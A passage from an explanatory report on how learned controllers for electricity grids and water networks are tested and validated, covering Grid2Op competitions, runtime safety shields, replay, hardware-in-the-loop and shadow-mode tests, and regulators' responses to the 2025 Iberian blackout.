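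Rykiel (1996) reports that researchers disagreed about whether ecological models can be validated or only shown to be wrong. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can check with high confidence that a program solves its equations, but that validation is the main bottleneck.

Taken as pure logic, the argument of Oreskes and colleagues applies equally to every scientific theory, including the ones engineers rely on to build bridges, so no one can use it to decide which simulator to trust. Grids and pipe networks are also less open than an aquifer, because people built them and can inspect most of the parts.

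Their empirical evidence is more worrying. In a review they cite, researchers compared the predictions of five groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, and modellers had calibrated several of them on a short record that didn't cover the range of natural conditions. Grid and water engineers have the same problem with extreme events. Oreskes and colleagues think models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions and challenging what people already believe, and they do not advise anyone to stop using models.

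### What the runs do establish

A controller's failure in simulation is more useful than a success because it gives engineers a specific case to investigate, where either the controller or the simulator has a fault. Many controller faults don't depend on fine details of the grid. If a programming mistake makes the controller connect reactors when the voltage is already low, the mistake will show up in almost any simulator, whatever its relay settings. Eppstein and Hines proposed using their collection of 148,243 different sets of dangerous outages to test controls meant to stop cascades. A controller that fails those tests should not be used on a real grid until someone finds out why.

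The runs are also good at catching regressions, which are faults that an update introduces into software that used to work. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same million cases. The simulator and its errors are the same for both, so if 40 cases that used to pass now fail, the update almost certainly caused the failures. Reusing the cases helps with this comparison, but it would make an estimate of the failure rate unreliable.

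Simulations can rank designs for a similar reason. The western grid that Clarfeld and colleagues studied had far too many dangerous triples to list, but nine of the ten lines that appeared most often in dangerous pairs were also among the ten most common in the triples they found. An engineer choosing which lines to strengthen could therefore learn a lot from the pairs alone. Clarfeld and colleagues also cite earlier work on the Polish grid, where the simulated risk of cascades fell dramatically, for a modest increase in cost, when power plants were scheduled as if three critical lines had half their actual capacity.

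Simulation ranks designs most reliably when the same model errors affect all of them. Suppose design A fails in 200 of a million simulated emergencies and design B in 600, three times as many. If the simulator also misses failures in another 2% of emergencies for both, the real failure rates are 2.02% and 2.06%, so A is only slightly better. But if A relies on solar plants staying connected through a voltage dip and B doesn't, the simulator might miss failures in 2% of emergencies for A and only 1% for B. The real rates would then be 2.02% and 1.06%, making B safer even though the simulation ranked A first.

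## How have learned grid and water controllers been tested?

Published tests of learned controllers mostly compare one design with another, and they use far fewer than a million cases. Those described below each ran between five and 1,000 simulated cases, and most measured how long the controller kept a simulated grid running.

### What developers claim

Brookhaven National Laboratory's planning tool uses neural networks to predict voltages and flows directly, so it doesn't have to solve the equations afresh for each case. In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, Brookhaven's Hendrik Hamann said the models can "evaluate billions of scenarios rapidly" and do so "accurately and robustly". He reported speedups of up to 1,000 times.

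This is useful to planners. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*, which introduces an open-source solver of this kind, predicts that they will need thousands or even millions of power-flow cases. But the tool looks for places where a data centre could connect to the grid and doesn't operate anything. Hamann did not claim that billions of scenarios prove a controller safe.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) makes the strongest claim about a controller. Its design adds a "safety shield", a program that checks each of a learned controller's actions before carrying it out. According to the abstract, "Safety is enforced as a runtime invariant, independent of policy quality or training distribution." An invariant is a condition that always holds, so the grid would stay safe however badly the controller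 had learned. The claim rests on the shield's design rather than on the number of tests, and the paper's own results contradict it, as explained below.

Other researchers are more cautious. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that "purely autonomous agents will not be deployed any time soon". Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, thinks AI could help with events like the Iberian blackout but argues that this will require stronger mathematical guarantees of safety. None of these developers claims that simulated contingencies alone prove a controller safe.

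### How Grid2Op works

Many learned grid controllers were developed in the same test environment, Grid2Op. Researchers at the French transmission operator RTE and their partners built this open-source software for a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". Grid2Op sends the loads, the generation and the network layout to a separate program that solves the power-flow equations, and then applies its own rules about what the controller may do and which lines trip.

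Each step usually represents five minutes. The controller receives the flow on every line and the output and demand at every point. It can then switch a line on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of power plants. By default, it can change only one substation and switch only one line per step. The solver then calculates the new flows, normally with the full alternating-current equations. A faster linear approximation is available for early training.

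Grid2Op sets its overload rule in *Parameters*. By default, a line disconnects after two steps above its thermal limit, or at once if the flow passes a higher threshold, such as twice the limit. The line then stays out of service for ten steps, or 50 minutes.

This rule is much stricter than those in the cascade simulators described earlier. In Grid2Op, a line that stays 5% above its limit is certain to trip within a few steps. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator, it has a 10% chance of tripping in each round of the calculation, and in the smallest version of OPA the chance is 3%. A controller trained in Grid2Op will therefore learn to avoid overloads, and overestimating their risk is probably safer than underestimating it. But the controller will also learn that a line at 99% of its limit never trips from overload, although a real line with a badly set relay might.

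A Grid2Op episode ends in a "game over" if any customer load or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the equations have no solution. Grid2Op then gives the controller no more observations until the user resets the environment, so it doesn't simulate anything after a blackout.

This strict definition of a blackout treats the loss of one small town like the loss of a whole country. In February 2021, Texas utilities disconnected 20,000 MW of demand to save the rest of the grid. In Grid2Op, disconnecting the first customer would have ended the episode, so a controller could not have learned to cut off some customers to protect the others. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, version 1.11.0 added an option to continue after a controller disconnects load or a generator. The option is off by default.

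The table shows how the standard setup treats the phenomena that mattered in real blackouts.

| Phenomenon | Treatment in the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Overloaded lines | They trip after a fixed delay, or at once if the overload is large |
| High or low voltage | The solver calculates it, but protection against voltage violations is only a plan in the documentation |
| Voltage collapse | The episode ends if the equations have no solution, without showing how the voltage fell |
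| Frequency | It never changes, because generation matches demand and losses at every step |
| Restoration | Lines can return to service, but there is no black start |

This setup cannot reproduce the Iberian cascade of overvoltage trips. These omissions suit the problem Grid2Op was designed for, relieving overloaded lines, which human operators do over minutes. A user can in principle connect a dynamic solver instead. Grid2Op's documentation calls it a research testbed that "has not been tested in 'production' context", so its developers do not present it as a way to certify a controller.

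### The 2020 competition

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known competition, which attracted over 300 participants. It used all or part of a standard 118-node test grid, with artificial but realistic demand and generation. Participants could train their controllers on the equivalent of hundreds of years of operation. The organisers then tested each controller on 24 hidden weeks of 2,016 steps each, two for each month of the year.

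One of the two tracks tested robustness, using an "opponent" program that disconnected heavily loaded power lines at random times. The other tested adaptability, using mixes of power generation that the controllers had not trained on.

For each week, a controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that did nothing, and 80 for reaching the end without a blackout. A controller that reached the end could earn up to 20 more points by cutting operating costs, but none did.

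| | Robustness | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Winning score | 59.3 | 51.1 |
| Second place | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Weeks that none of the leading controllers finished | 9 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

In the robustness track, the winner, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, more than doubled the score of about 25 set by the organisers' own rule-based program. The problem was hard, with more than 70,000 possible switching actions. The hidden weeks made the result more trustworthy, because one team that had done well in the earlier rounds lost ten points on them through overfitting.

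The second-best entry in the adaptability track used no learning. It chose from a fixed list of about 200 switching actions by trying them in the simulator, and it finished less than two points behind the winner. Marot and colleagues point out that this limits how much of the improvement one can credit to machine learning.

At least nine points of the winning score in the robustness track must have come from weeks that ended in a blackout, in which the winner only lasted longer than a controller that did nothing. Even if the winner had completed all 15 of the weeks that anyone finished, those weeks would have contributed only 15 × 80 / 24 = 50 points to its average.

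Almost all of the nine unfinished weeks in the robustness track were in winter, when demand was highest. In the adaptability track, all seven unfinished weeks had a high share of renewable generation, either 27% or 32%. The 32% mix was slightly outside the training range of 10% to 30%, but the 27% mix was inside it, so extrapolation can't explain all the failures. Some of these weeks may have been impossible for any controller to finish. Still, the controllers failed most often when the simulated grid was under the most strain, and this doesn't account for any error in the simulator.

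The top ten teams in each track all used controllers that tried actions in the simulator before taking them. In the competition, this preview is nearly perfect because it uses the same kind of calculation as the test. On a real grid, the preview would contain model error, and the competition cannot measure how much that would worsen the controllers' performance.

### Attacks and alarms

The opponent in the competition was fairly weak. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) describes an opponent that could disconnect one line for four hours, no more than once every 24 hours. That allows at most 168 attacks over 24 weeks. The designers set these limits because an unrestricted opponent would be unrealistic and probably impossible to beat. The limits are reasonable for a competition, but they exclude storms that bring down several lines in an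 hour.

*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) simulates a natural disaster that keeps getting worse by using a much more aggressive opponent, which can attack heavily loaded lines at every step. This is harsher than a real storm in one way, since storms don't target the busiest lines. It is milder in another, because the opponent only disconnects lines, while the Texas freeze disabled power plants and their fuel supply at the same time.

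Training a grid controller against an opponent seems to help it avoid blackouts. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), researchers further trained an existing controller against a program that had learned which power lines to attack. In ten evaluation episodes without attacks, the retrained controller had no blackouts, while every other version had at least one. Ten episodes are too few to estimate its failure rate with much confidence.

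The 2021 competition also tested whether a controller could warn human operators before it failed. Marot and colleagues gave each controller an "attention budget" that shrank with every alarm, so that it could not raise alarms all the time. An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the blackout, ideally 35, so that an operator would have time to study the problem. If a blackout came without a useful alarm, the controller lost 200 points on that week's alarm score.

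On 28 April 2025, the first Iberian oscillations began at 12:03, half an hour before the collapse. An alarm raised then for the right region would have scored 80 of the 100 alarm points under these rules. But a steady-state simulation contains no oscillations, so a controller trained in one would not have encountered this warning sign.

A later version of the test asks the controller to say, at each step, whether it could survive the loss of a particular line for the next hour. Its rewards apply when an attack follows:

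| | Controller survives | Controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| It raised an alert | −1 | +2 |
| It raised no alert | +1 | −10 |

If the chance of failure is *p*, the average reward is 3*p* − 1 for an alert and 1 − 11*p* for silence, so an alert is the better choice when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. Silence therefore does not mean that the grid is safe. A controller that maximizes its average reward will stay silent when it estimates a 10% chance of a blackout, and that estimate comes from the simulator.

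### Reading one test record closely

Malik's paper reports results for several versions of a controller, which makes it a good example of what a test record can and cannot support. Before each action, a shield simulates one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would exceed its limit. In the paper's appendix, the threshold is 98% of the limit, and the controller can only disconnect one line or do nothing. It does nothing when the shield rejects its choice.

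Malik trained the controllers on a 14-node grid, then tested them on the same grid in 20 episodes of at most 200 steps, with forced line outages. In the full design, a two-level controller chooses broad goals for the network's layout, and the shield does the checking.

| Version | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
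| Simple controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The improvement is large. With the shield, the simple controller survived about three times as long, and the full design survived every episode.

These results contradict the claim that safety is an invariant. Even with the shield, the simple controller's peak line loading averaged 14% above the limit. The controller also survived only 158 steps on average, so at least five of its 20 episodes must have ended early. This is probably because an outage can overload a line whatever the controller does next. The shield can then reject every action, but doing nothing leaves the line overloaded.

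Safety also depended on the quality of the controller. A shield checked the actions of two versions, but one lost the grid several times, while the full design never did. The shield in the full design intervened only about once every four episodes, so the two-level controller was mostly responsible for the perfect record.

The episodes were also short. Each had 200 five-minute steps, which cover 16 hours and 40 minutes, about a tenth of a competition week, so an episode that began at midnight would end before the evening peak in demand. Surviving all 20 episodes shows only that the failure rate in this test is below about 14%, by the zero-failure formula from the previous section.

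Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them, and presents the result as strong evidence that the design generalises. All four versions survived the full 200 steps, including the simple controller with no shield. Its line loading peaked at 88%, compared with 87% for the full design. The test was too easy to show whether the shield or the second level helped, and it probably used only five episodes, the paper's default. It gives some support to the claim that a controller can move to a new grid, but not to the claim that simple controllers are inadequate.

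Nobody seems to have checked the paper carefully. It describes the larger grid as having 118 nodes in one passage and 59 lines in another, but a connected network of 118 nodes needs at least 117 lines. It also still contains an instruction to replace the placeholder figures.

The most important limit is that the shield looks ahead using the same simulator that runs the test. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute. If that substitute had flow errors like those in the earlier relay example, the shield would sometimes approve an action that overloads the real line. The test could not show this, because the shield's predictions had no such errors.

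### Stopping a cascade

Zhou and colleagues, whose controller disconnects lines to stop cascades, also built their test on Grid2Op but replaced its rules for failure. When the grid splits, their program balances generation and demand in each island, disconnects customers where necessary, and continues the simulation. The standard setup leaves out the breakup of the grid. On the 118-node grid, the cascades began with the loss of two to four lines. These initial losses included groups of lines that meet at one node, because such groups fail together unusually often in historical records.

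Zhou and colleagues attribute the controller's small effect on lost load to how they scored it. In each round of the cascade, the formula subtracts about one point for every line that trips, plus a fraction of a point equal to the share of the remaining load that customers lose. Cutting off every remaining customer therefore lowers the score about as much as losing one line, unless the power-flow calculation fails, which subtracts another 100 points.

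The fault is in the objective, so a more accurate simulator would not correct it. A test that reported only the controller's total score would have hidden the fault, but Zhou and colleagues reported lines and load separately.

Their method assumes there is time to act. In historical records, successive rounds of line outages are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, which is long enough for a computer to choose an action and for an operator to check it. The assumption fits the slow overloads at the start of many cascades, but not the 24-second cascade in Iberia.

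### Emergencies that last seconds

Grid2Op simulates the grid in five-minute steps, but the Iberian cascade lasted only about 25 seconds. A controller that decides which customers to disconnect in such an emergency therefore has to train on a dynamic simulation with steps of a fraction of a second.

Zhou and colleagues cite two studies of learned emergency control as promising. The trade blog TMCnet reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory hopes to automate the first response to grid disturbances and replace fixed response plans with adaptive ones.

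A dynamic simulation is necessary for testing such a controller but may not be sufficient. Suppose engineers train it to disconnect customers when frequency falls, but their simulator omits the overvoltage protection on power plants. The controller learns that disconnecting more customers always helps. On a grid like Spain's in April 2025, disconnecting customers could raise the voltage and trip more plants, which would lower the frequency further and lead the controller to disconnect still more customers. Readers of such a test should therefore check which protection settings the simulator included, as well as how many faults it simulated.

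Laboratory tests can replace part of the simulation with real equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a controller that coordinates local equipment to hold the voltage steady. Researchers developed it in simulation, then connected commercial inverters and battery hardware to a grid that was still simulated, in real time. Because the inverters run their actual software, the test can expose errors like those NERC found in models of solar plants.

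### Pumps, tanks and drains

Engineers can test a learned pump controller in much the same way, using a hydraulic simulator such as EPANET instead of the power-flow solver. Episode length matters even more here, because stored water can delay the visible effects of a bad decision for days.

In the earlier storage example, a city's tanks run dry after about 56 hours. At the end of a 24-hour test, they still hold more than half their water, so even a controller that does nothing about the shortage passes. A 72-hour test would reveal the failure.

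A short episode can also teach a controller to leave too little water in storage. If its score depends on the cost of electricity over one day, it can save money by pumping less and finishing the day with nearly empty tanks, and the test does not include the next day's shortage. Engineers can prevent this by rewarding the controller for the water left in storage, but they then have to decide how much that water is worth in an emergency.

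A drainage controller opens and closes gates to hold back stormwater or release it. In a severe storm some flooding may be unavoidable, and the controller should then direct the water to a park rather than into basements. It can learn this only if the simulation continues after the first overflow and calculates where the water goes. A test that ended at the first overflow would have the same weakness as Grid2Op's rule that any lost load is a blackout.

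The test also has to give the controller realistic rainfall readings rather than the exact rainfall used in the simulation. Engineers could multiply each reading by a random factor between about 0.5 and almost 3, the range of corrections in Luleå. This would take almost no work and make the test much more realistic.

### Use on real networks

Utilities already use AI, though mostly for jobs in which a person or an ordinary program makes the final decision. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) lists maintenance planning and demand forecasting among the applications and reports that uneven results and a lack of audit trails are holding back wider use. One expert told her publication that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

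Validation after a real disturbance means comparing the learned controller with its simulator, which requires records of what the controller observed and which action it chose. Without those records, engineers could replay the grid's behaviour but not the controller's.

Some electricity customers already use automatic control. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that move electricity use to cheaper hours. RAND's researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, when the grid was under strain. The building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Moving demand to other hours also improved reserves but had little effect on prices. These gains are useful in difficult weather, but they were modelled rather than measured on the grid.

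RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators. As it gave AI to more of the operators, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to those actions. This resembles the earlier example in which a controller and human operators both corrected the same voltage error. The competitions would not reveal this problem because each controller in them operates the grid alone.

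The evidence for the competition controllers so far comes from simulation. The 2020 competition, Malik's tests and Zhou and colleagues' tests all used standard test grids, and none compared a controller's results with measurements from a real network. Marot and colleagues expect the first industrial use to be software that recommends actions to operators, similar to a system Google developed for cooling its data centres.

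### Which extreme conditions the tests contained

The table covers the grid tests whose rules are described in most detail above. In all of them, an overloaded line can trip and cause other lines to trip.

| Test | Outages | Unstable voltage or frequency | Loss of customers | Restoration after a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 competition, robustness track | One line at a time, at most once a day | No | Ends the episode | No |
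| 2020 competition, adaptability track | Planned maintenance and unfamiliar generation mixes | No | Ends the episode | No |
| Malik, 14-node grid | Forced line outages | No | Ends the episode | No |
| Malik, larger grid | No forced outages described | No | Ends the episode | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, 118-node grid | Two to four lines at the start | No | Included, and the cascade continues | No |

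## Which other tests help, and how much authority does the evidence justify?

Besides fully simulated tests like these, engineers have five other kinds, each of which replaces part of the simulation with something real.

| Test | What is real | What is still simulated or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded disturbance | The event and the readings | The network's response to any different action |
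| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The relay, inverter or controller on the bench | The rest of the network |
| Staged field test | The network and its equipment | Any severe disturbance |
| Live black-start test | The plant and a dead section of grid | Usually the customers, and trouble elsewhere |
| Shadow mode | Live readings, including faulty ones | The effect of the controller's actions |

### Replaying a disturbance

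Engineers replay a disturbance by feeding the controller the recorded readings in order and noting what it would have done at each step. This takes little effort once the recordings exist, and the conditions can be as extreme as any the grid has been through. A replay can show whether the controller would have raised an alarm in time, coped with missing readings or proposed something obviously harmful.

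It can't show how the grid would have responded to a different action. Suppose a controller reading the Iberian record proposes connecting a reactor at 12:32:30. The recording continues with the voltages of a grid in which nobody connected it. Engineers can estimate the missing response by running a simulator twice:

estimated voltage = recorded voltage + (simulated voltage with the action − simulated voltage without it).

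If the recording shows 418 kV, and the simulator gives 410 kV without the reactor and 404 kV with it, the estimated voltage with the reactor is 418 − 6 = 412 kV. The simulator is 8 kV too low, but this error cancels out if it is the same in both runs. If a plant really tripped when the voltage reached 415 kV, however, the estimate implies that it would have stayed connected with the reactor in place. The rest of the recording comes from a grid that had lost the plant, so the engineers have to rely on the simulator alone from that point.

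A large archive of ordinary operation doesn't fully solve this. Operators tend to connect reactors when the voltage is already rising, so the archive often shows high voltage after a reactor is connected. A program could wrongly learn that reactors raise the voltage. Statisticians can correct for this if the archive contains everything the operators were reacting to, but it rarely includes their telephone calls, which can also affect their decisions.

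Replay also needs an accurate starting state. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the European expert panel wants operators to save a snapshot of their common grid model promptly after an unexpected event. The panel also wants them to make more use of phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed measurements of voltage and its phase angle. Digital Substation reports that too few were in place to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout.

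### Real devices in a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the grid in real time, and amplifiers turn the calculated voltages and currents into real ones at the terminals of a relay or inverter. If the relay trips, its signal goes back to the computer, which opens the simulated line and recalculates the flows. Tripping therefore affects what the relay measures next, unlike in a simple bench test.

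Engineers can expose a device to the voltages that occur in a blackout without putting anyone at risk. Sandia's researchers did this with commercial inverters under milder conditions. Such tests are probably the best way to find wrong thresholds and hidden rules, such as the counting of voltage dips by a data centre's power supply. But they require a laboratory and a lot of time. If a country has 40 types of inverter with five software versions each, and each combination takes two days to test, one laboratory needs 400 working days.

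The device on the bench may also differ from the one in the field. NERC warns that a firmware update can reset control parameters to their factory defaults. A test of the inverter alone would also miss problems elsewhere in the plant. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), from its working group on inverter-based resources, list failed backup power supplies and vibration sensors among the reasons individual wind turbines tripped during grid faults.

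### Tests on the real network

A staged field test makes a small, planned change to the real network, such as switching a reactor or sending a plant a false frequency signal, and measures what happens. It can show how strongly the equipment responds while operating within its limits. But a test that moves the voltage by 2 kV does not show how a relay that acts 20 kV higher will behave.

Planned tests also run under cleaner conditions than real events. In its alert, NERC tells owners to judge staged tests and real frequency events by different criteria. According to the Texas minutes, some plants measured the frequency wrongly during faults, and their controllers then kept turbines and inverters from operating properly. A test with a clean frequency signal would probably not have revealed this.

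Operators can still gradually extend the range of conditions in which a controller runs. In April 2026, Britain reached a record of 98.8% zero-carbon generation for half an hour, and UKERC expects the British system operator to try running without gas plants for short periods before doing so routinely. A utility could introduce a learned controller in the same way, for an hour at a time on mild days with operators watching. Water utilities could go further, because tanks keep customers supplied while a pump is off. With the fire service informed, they could shut down a pumping station for an hour at night to test how the controller responds.

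Live black-start tests are the only planned tests that put part of a real grid into the restorative state. They are expensive because the plant must stop its normal work and crews must isolate a section of the network. A plant that starts perfectly on its own can still fail when it has to supply customers. T&D World reports that the European panel therefore wants the tests to account, where possible, for how users of the planned island will behave.

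Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, has since examined the 2025 restoration by inspecting nine hydroelectric stations and a distribution company. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the process comprehensively. Some of the plants in the contingency plans were unavailable when operators needed them. The regulator wants Red Eléctrica to prevent planned outages from coinciding. If two plants each spend five weeks a year in maintenance, staggering those weeks always leaves one available, instead of leaving none for five weeks when they fully overlap.

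### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a controller receives live readings and recommends actions but can't carry them out. Operators run the network as usual, and engineers later compare the operators' decisions with the controller's recommendations. Unlike a simulation, shadow mode exposes the controller to frozen sensors, late data and mislabelled equipment. It costs little and puts customers at no risk as long as the recommendations don't distract the operators.

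Like replay, shadow mode doesn't show what effect a different action would have had. But it continuously records how far the simulator's forecasts differ from what happens next, and roboticists measure this gap to set a safety margin. A few months might be enough to measure it well for ordinary conditions.

For emergencies it takes much longer. If a region has one serious emergency every ten years on average, the chance that a two-year trial includes at least one is

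1 − e^(−2/10) = 0.18.

Twenty regions running the same trial could expect four emergencies in total, which would be far more useful, provided the regions shared their records and their grids were similar enough to compare.

### What NERC and the European panel asked for

In its 2025 alert, NERC asks for checks on inverter-based resources at every stage. Planners should obtain reports that compare each model with the product's measured response, and reports that match the model's parameters to the settings on site. Before a new plant enters full commercial operation, its model should contain the settings as built and reproduce how the plant performs in the field. NERC also wants planners to recheck plants already running, and owners to check the effect of any change, including new firmware, before making it.

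*Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, published by MRO, the reliability organisation for part of central North America, explains how models and plants came to differ. Plant owners needed only basic models of the grid, while planners studied the whole system in detail. This division worked for heavy rotating generators, whose response follows from physics. But an inverter's response depends on software, and installed plants often differ from their designs.

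NERC first tried voluntary guidelines but found that owners were not following them. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7% of owners were submitting both the standard and the manufacturer's models to planners. The 2025 alert is only a little stronger. Companies had to reply by 18 August 2025, but they could answer "No Plans to Update", and NERC can't penalise them for not taking the actions in the alert.

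Performance in Texas shows some signs of improvement. ERCOT reported that every event in 2025 in which inverter-based resources failed to ride through a fault involved less than 500 MW, compared with about 1,100 MW at Odessa in 2021. Luck may explain part of the difference, since the size of such an event depends on where the fault happens. The alert also came out in May, too late to have changed much that year. The figure measures only lost generation, so the models could still predict it wrongly. In February 2026 Texas RE, the regional reliability body, was still planning to follow up on companies' replies.

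Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes several of the European panel's 21 recommendations that concern testing. Grid operators should check protection settings, including voltage thresholds and time delays, on power plants and on the transformers that connect groups of them. They should also collect real-time data good enough to validate the controls that damp oscillations. After any unexpected disconnection, according to T&D World, they should compare what the equipment did with what the rules require. At least ten disconnections during the blackout did not meet those requirements.

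Red Eléctrica mistakenly assumed that plants would meet their voltage-control obligations. By routinely comparing its calculation with ordinary records, it could have found and corrected the mistake before the blackout on 28 April. Enlit reports that mismatches between expected and actual reactive power had already occurred in Spain before that date.

In July 2026, Spain's CNMC changed the operating rules for voltage control so that plants of 1 MW or more can follow fixed voltage or reactive-power targets even without real-time communications (El Español, *CNMC modifica procedimientos de operación para incentivar que las renovables participen*, 2026). It also raised the payment for plants that follow targets in real time. By the end of October, operators could use about 15,000 MW of renewable plants for voltage control, out of a possible 32,500 MW (Acosta, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW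 de renovables para dar un empujón*, 2026). The available capacity had grown by 5,000 MW in three months.

This should make the same cascade less likely. It also means a simulator fitted to the April 2025 events no longer describes the Spanish grid, so engineers will have to validate the new voltage response separately.

### Limiting what a controller may do

These tests will take years to cover emergencies, if they ever do, and utilities have to decide what a controller may do in the meantime. They could sensibly let it act only within its validated range, but it would need a way to detect when it has left that range. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the grid operators' coordinated calculations showed that the system was N-1 secure, according to Digital Substation. A minute before the collapse, the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV, with no notable oscillations. A controller that relied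 on those three measures would have kept full authority until the cascade was about to begin.

Forecast errors are a better warning sign, because they can reveal a problem that nobody thought to list. Suppose the errors in the simulator's voltage forecasts ordinarily follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 kV, and the controller compares forecasts with readings every five minutes. If it withdraws whenever a reading is more than 3 kV off, it will withdraw needlessly about 280 times a year. A 5 kV threshold reduces this to about once in 17 years. But EPRI found voltage changes of more than 15 kV in 30 seconds that morning, and a controller that checks every five minutes could miss such a change until it was over.

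A controller's authority can also depend on how reversible each action is. Operators can quickly reverse a mistake with a reactor, but restoring power doesn't undo the outage customers have already had. A utility might therefore let a controller switch reactors by itself but require approval before it disconnects anyone. This limit works even when nobody has noticed that conditions have changed, but it protects less in a fast cascade, where a normally reversible action may do permanent damage before anyone reverses it.

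Runtime checks, such as the shield in Malik's controller, catch many errors but depend on accurate forecasts. They may also not look far enough ahead. In the earlier example of a city whose tanks run dry after 56 hours, a check that looks one hour ahead would approve doing nothing for the first 55. Malik lists looking several steps ahead as future work, particularly for overloads that develop slowly.

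For Malik's full design, the number of rejected actions rose from an average of 0.25 per episode on the small grid to between 10 and 12 on the larger, unfamiliar one. The controller survived on both grids, but an engineer who saw that increase on a real network would have good reason to reduce the controller's authority before anything failed.

When a learned controller fails a check, something else has to act, such as a simple fallback controller with the rule "connect one reactor if the voltage stays above 420 kV for two seconds". Engineers can read such a rule and test it thoroughly with real relays. But the fallback can only use the equipment that the learned controller has left available. If the learned controller saves money by keeping only two reactors in reserve and the fallback needs four, the fallback will fail even though its rule is correct. The learned controller therefore has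 to keep the network in a state from which the fallback can recover, and engineers have to test the two together.

A simple rule can also be wrong, as automatic load shedding was for the rising voltage in Iberia, but engineers can see what the rule lacks. They could add a voltage condition and test the new version within weeks. To fix a learned controller, they would have to retrain it and then look for new faults.

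Human approval is the most familiar safeguard, but whether it helps depends on how much time operators have. Suppose 5 of a controller's 100 recommendations in emergencies are wrong, and operators catch 3 of them. If review causes no harmful delay, approval reduces the failures from 5 to 2. If review also delays 4 of the 95 good actions until they are too late, there are 6 failures, one more than without approval.

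### The handover problem

A controller that withdraws at the edge of its validated range hands over to people when they are busiest. The effect on their workload can be much larger than the number of extra tasks suggests. Suppose tasks reach an operator at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and the operator can complete *μ* per hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is

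1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

An operator who can complete 12 tasks an hour and receives 8 finishes each one an average of 15 minutes after it arrives. If the controller withdraws and the operator takes over 3 more tasks an hour, the average rises to 60 minutes. The operator may also be out of practice, because the controller has been doing those tasks on all the easier days.

For fast events, no amount of practice is enough. The margin a controller has to leave when it hands over is

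margin = rate of change × time the successor needs to take effect.

At the rate EPRI recorded, about 0.5 kV per second, an automatic fallback that takes four seconds needs a margin of 2 kV. A person who takes two minutes to understand the situation and act needs 60 kV, which is more than the entire normal European range for a 400 kV grid (380 to 420 kV). The voltage rose even faster in the final cascade. In Iberia, a person who took over after the Granada trip would not have had time to act, because the grid separated from the rest of Europe 24 seconds later.

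A controller that works on a scale of seconds has to hand over to another automatic system. For slower problems, utilities can make handover to people much easier. A controller could warn operators half an hour before it is predicted to reach its limit, as alarms had to do in the 2021 competition. It could hand over control one function at a time, or stop acting but keep forecasting. Operators could also run the network by hand for a few hours every week, so that taking over is routine.

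Sometimes a controller should keep operating outside its validated range. If nothing else can act in time, engineers need to test the consequences of withdrawing it as they would those of any other action. A controller that can detect only that its forecasts have become unreliable might still do less harm by holding the voltage steady than by leaving it alone. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can provide part of the evidence on whether it would.

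### Compared with what?

All of these restrictions assume that the existing arrangements are safer. Supporters of learned control can fairly reply that nobody has tested operators and existing automation very well in extreme conditions either. The Spanish regulator's findings on restoration support this reply, as does the fact that the established protocol against oscillations raised the voltage before the blackout. Requiring a learned controller to be validated in every emergency would hold it to a standard the current system doesn't meet, so the two should be compared on how often and how badly they fail.

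Delay also carries risks. UKERC notes that when the blackout happened, Spain's system operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements. If a controller is better than the current arrangements, every year of extra testing leaves customers with the worse option.

It is hard to know whether the learned controller is better than the operators. Suppose operators have failed in 2 of 20 comparable emergencies, an estimated failure rate of 10% (95% confidence interval 1% to 32%). The controller has no record in real emergencies, and it would have to handle 29 of them without a failure to show that its rate is below 10%. If its true rate is 5%, it has a 23% chance of passing this test. A utility that insists on such proof will therefore probably reject a controller that is better than its operators.

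The lack of data doesn't make the two options equal, however. Operators have at least been through real emergencies, and they can improvise with information that never reaches a controller, as the crews in Austin did. Their mistakes are also less likely to coincide, because each control room has a different crew, whereas copies of one controller would probably all make the same mistake in the same conditions. An average failure rate doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal if the worst outcome is a blackout across several regions at once.

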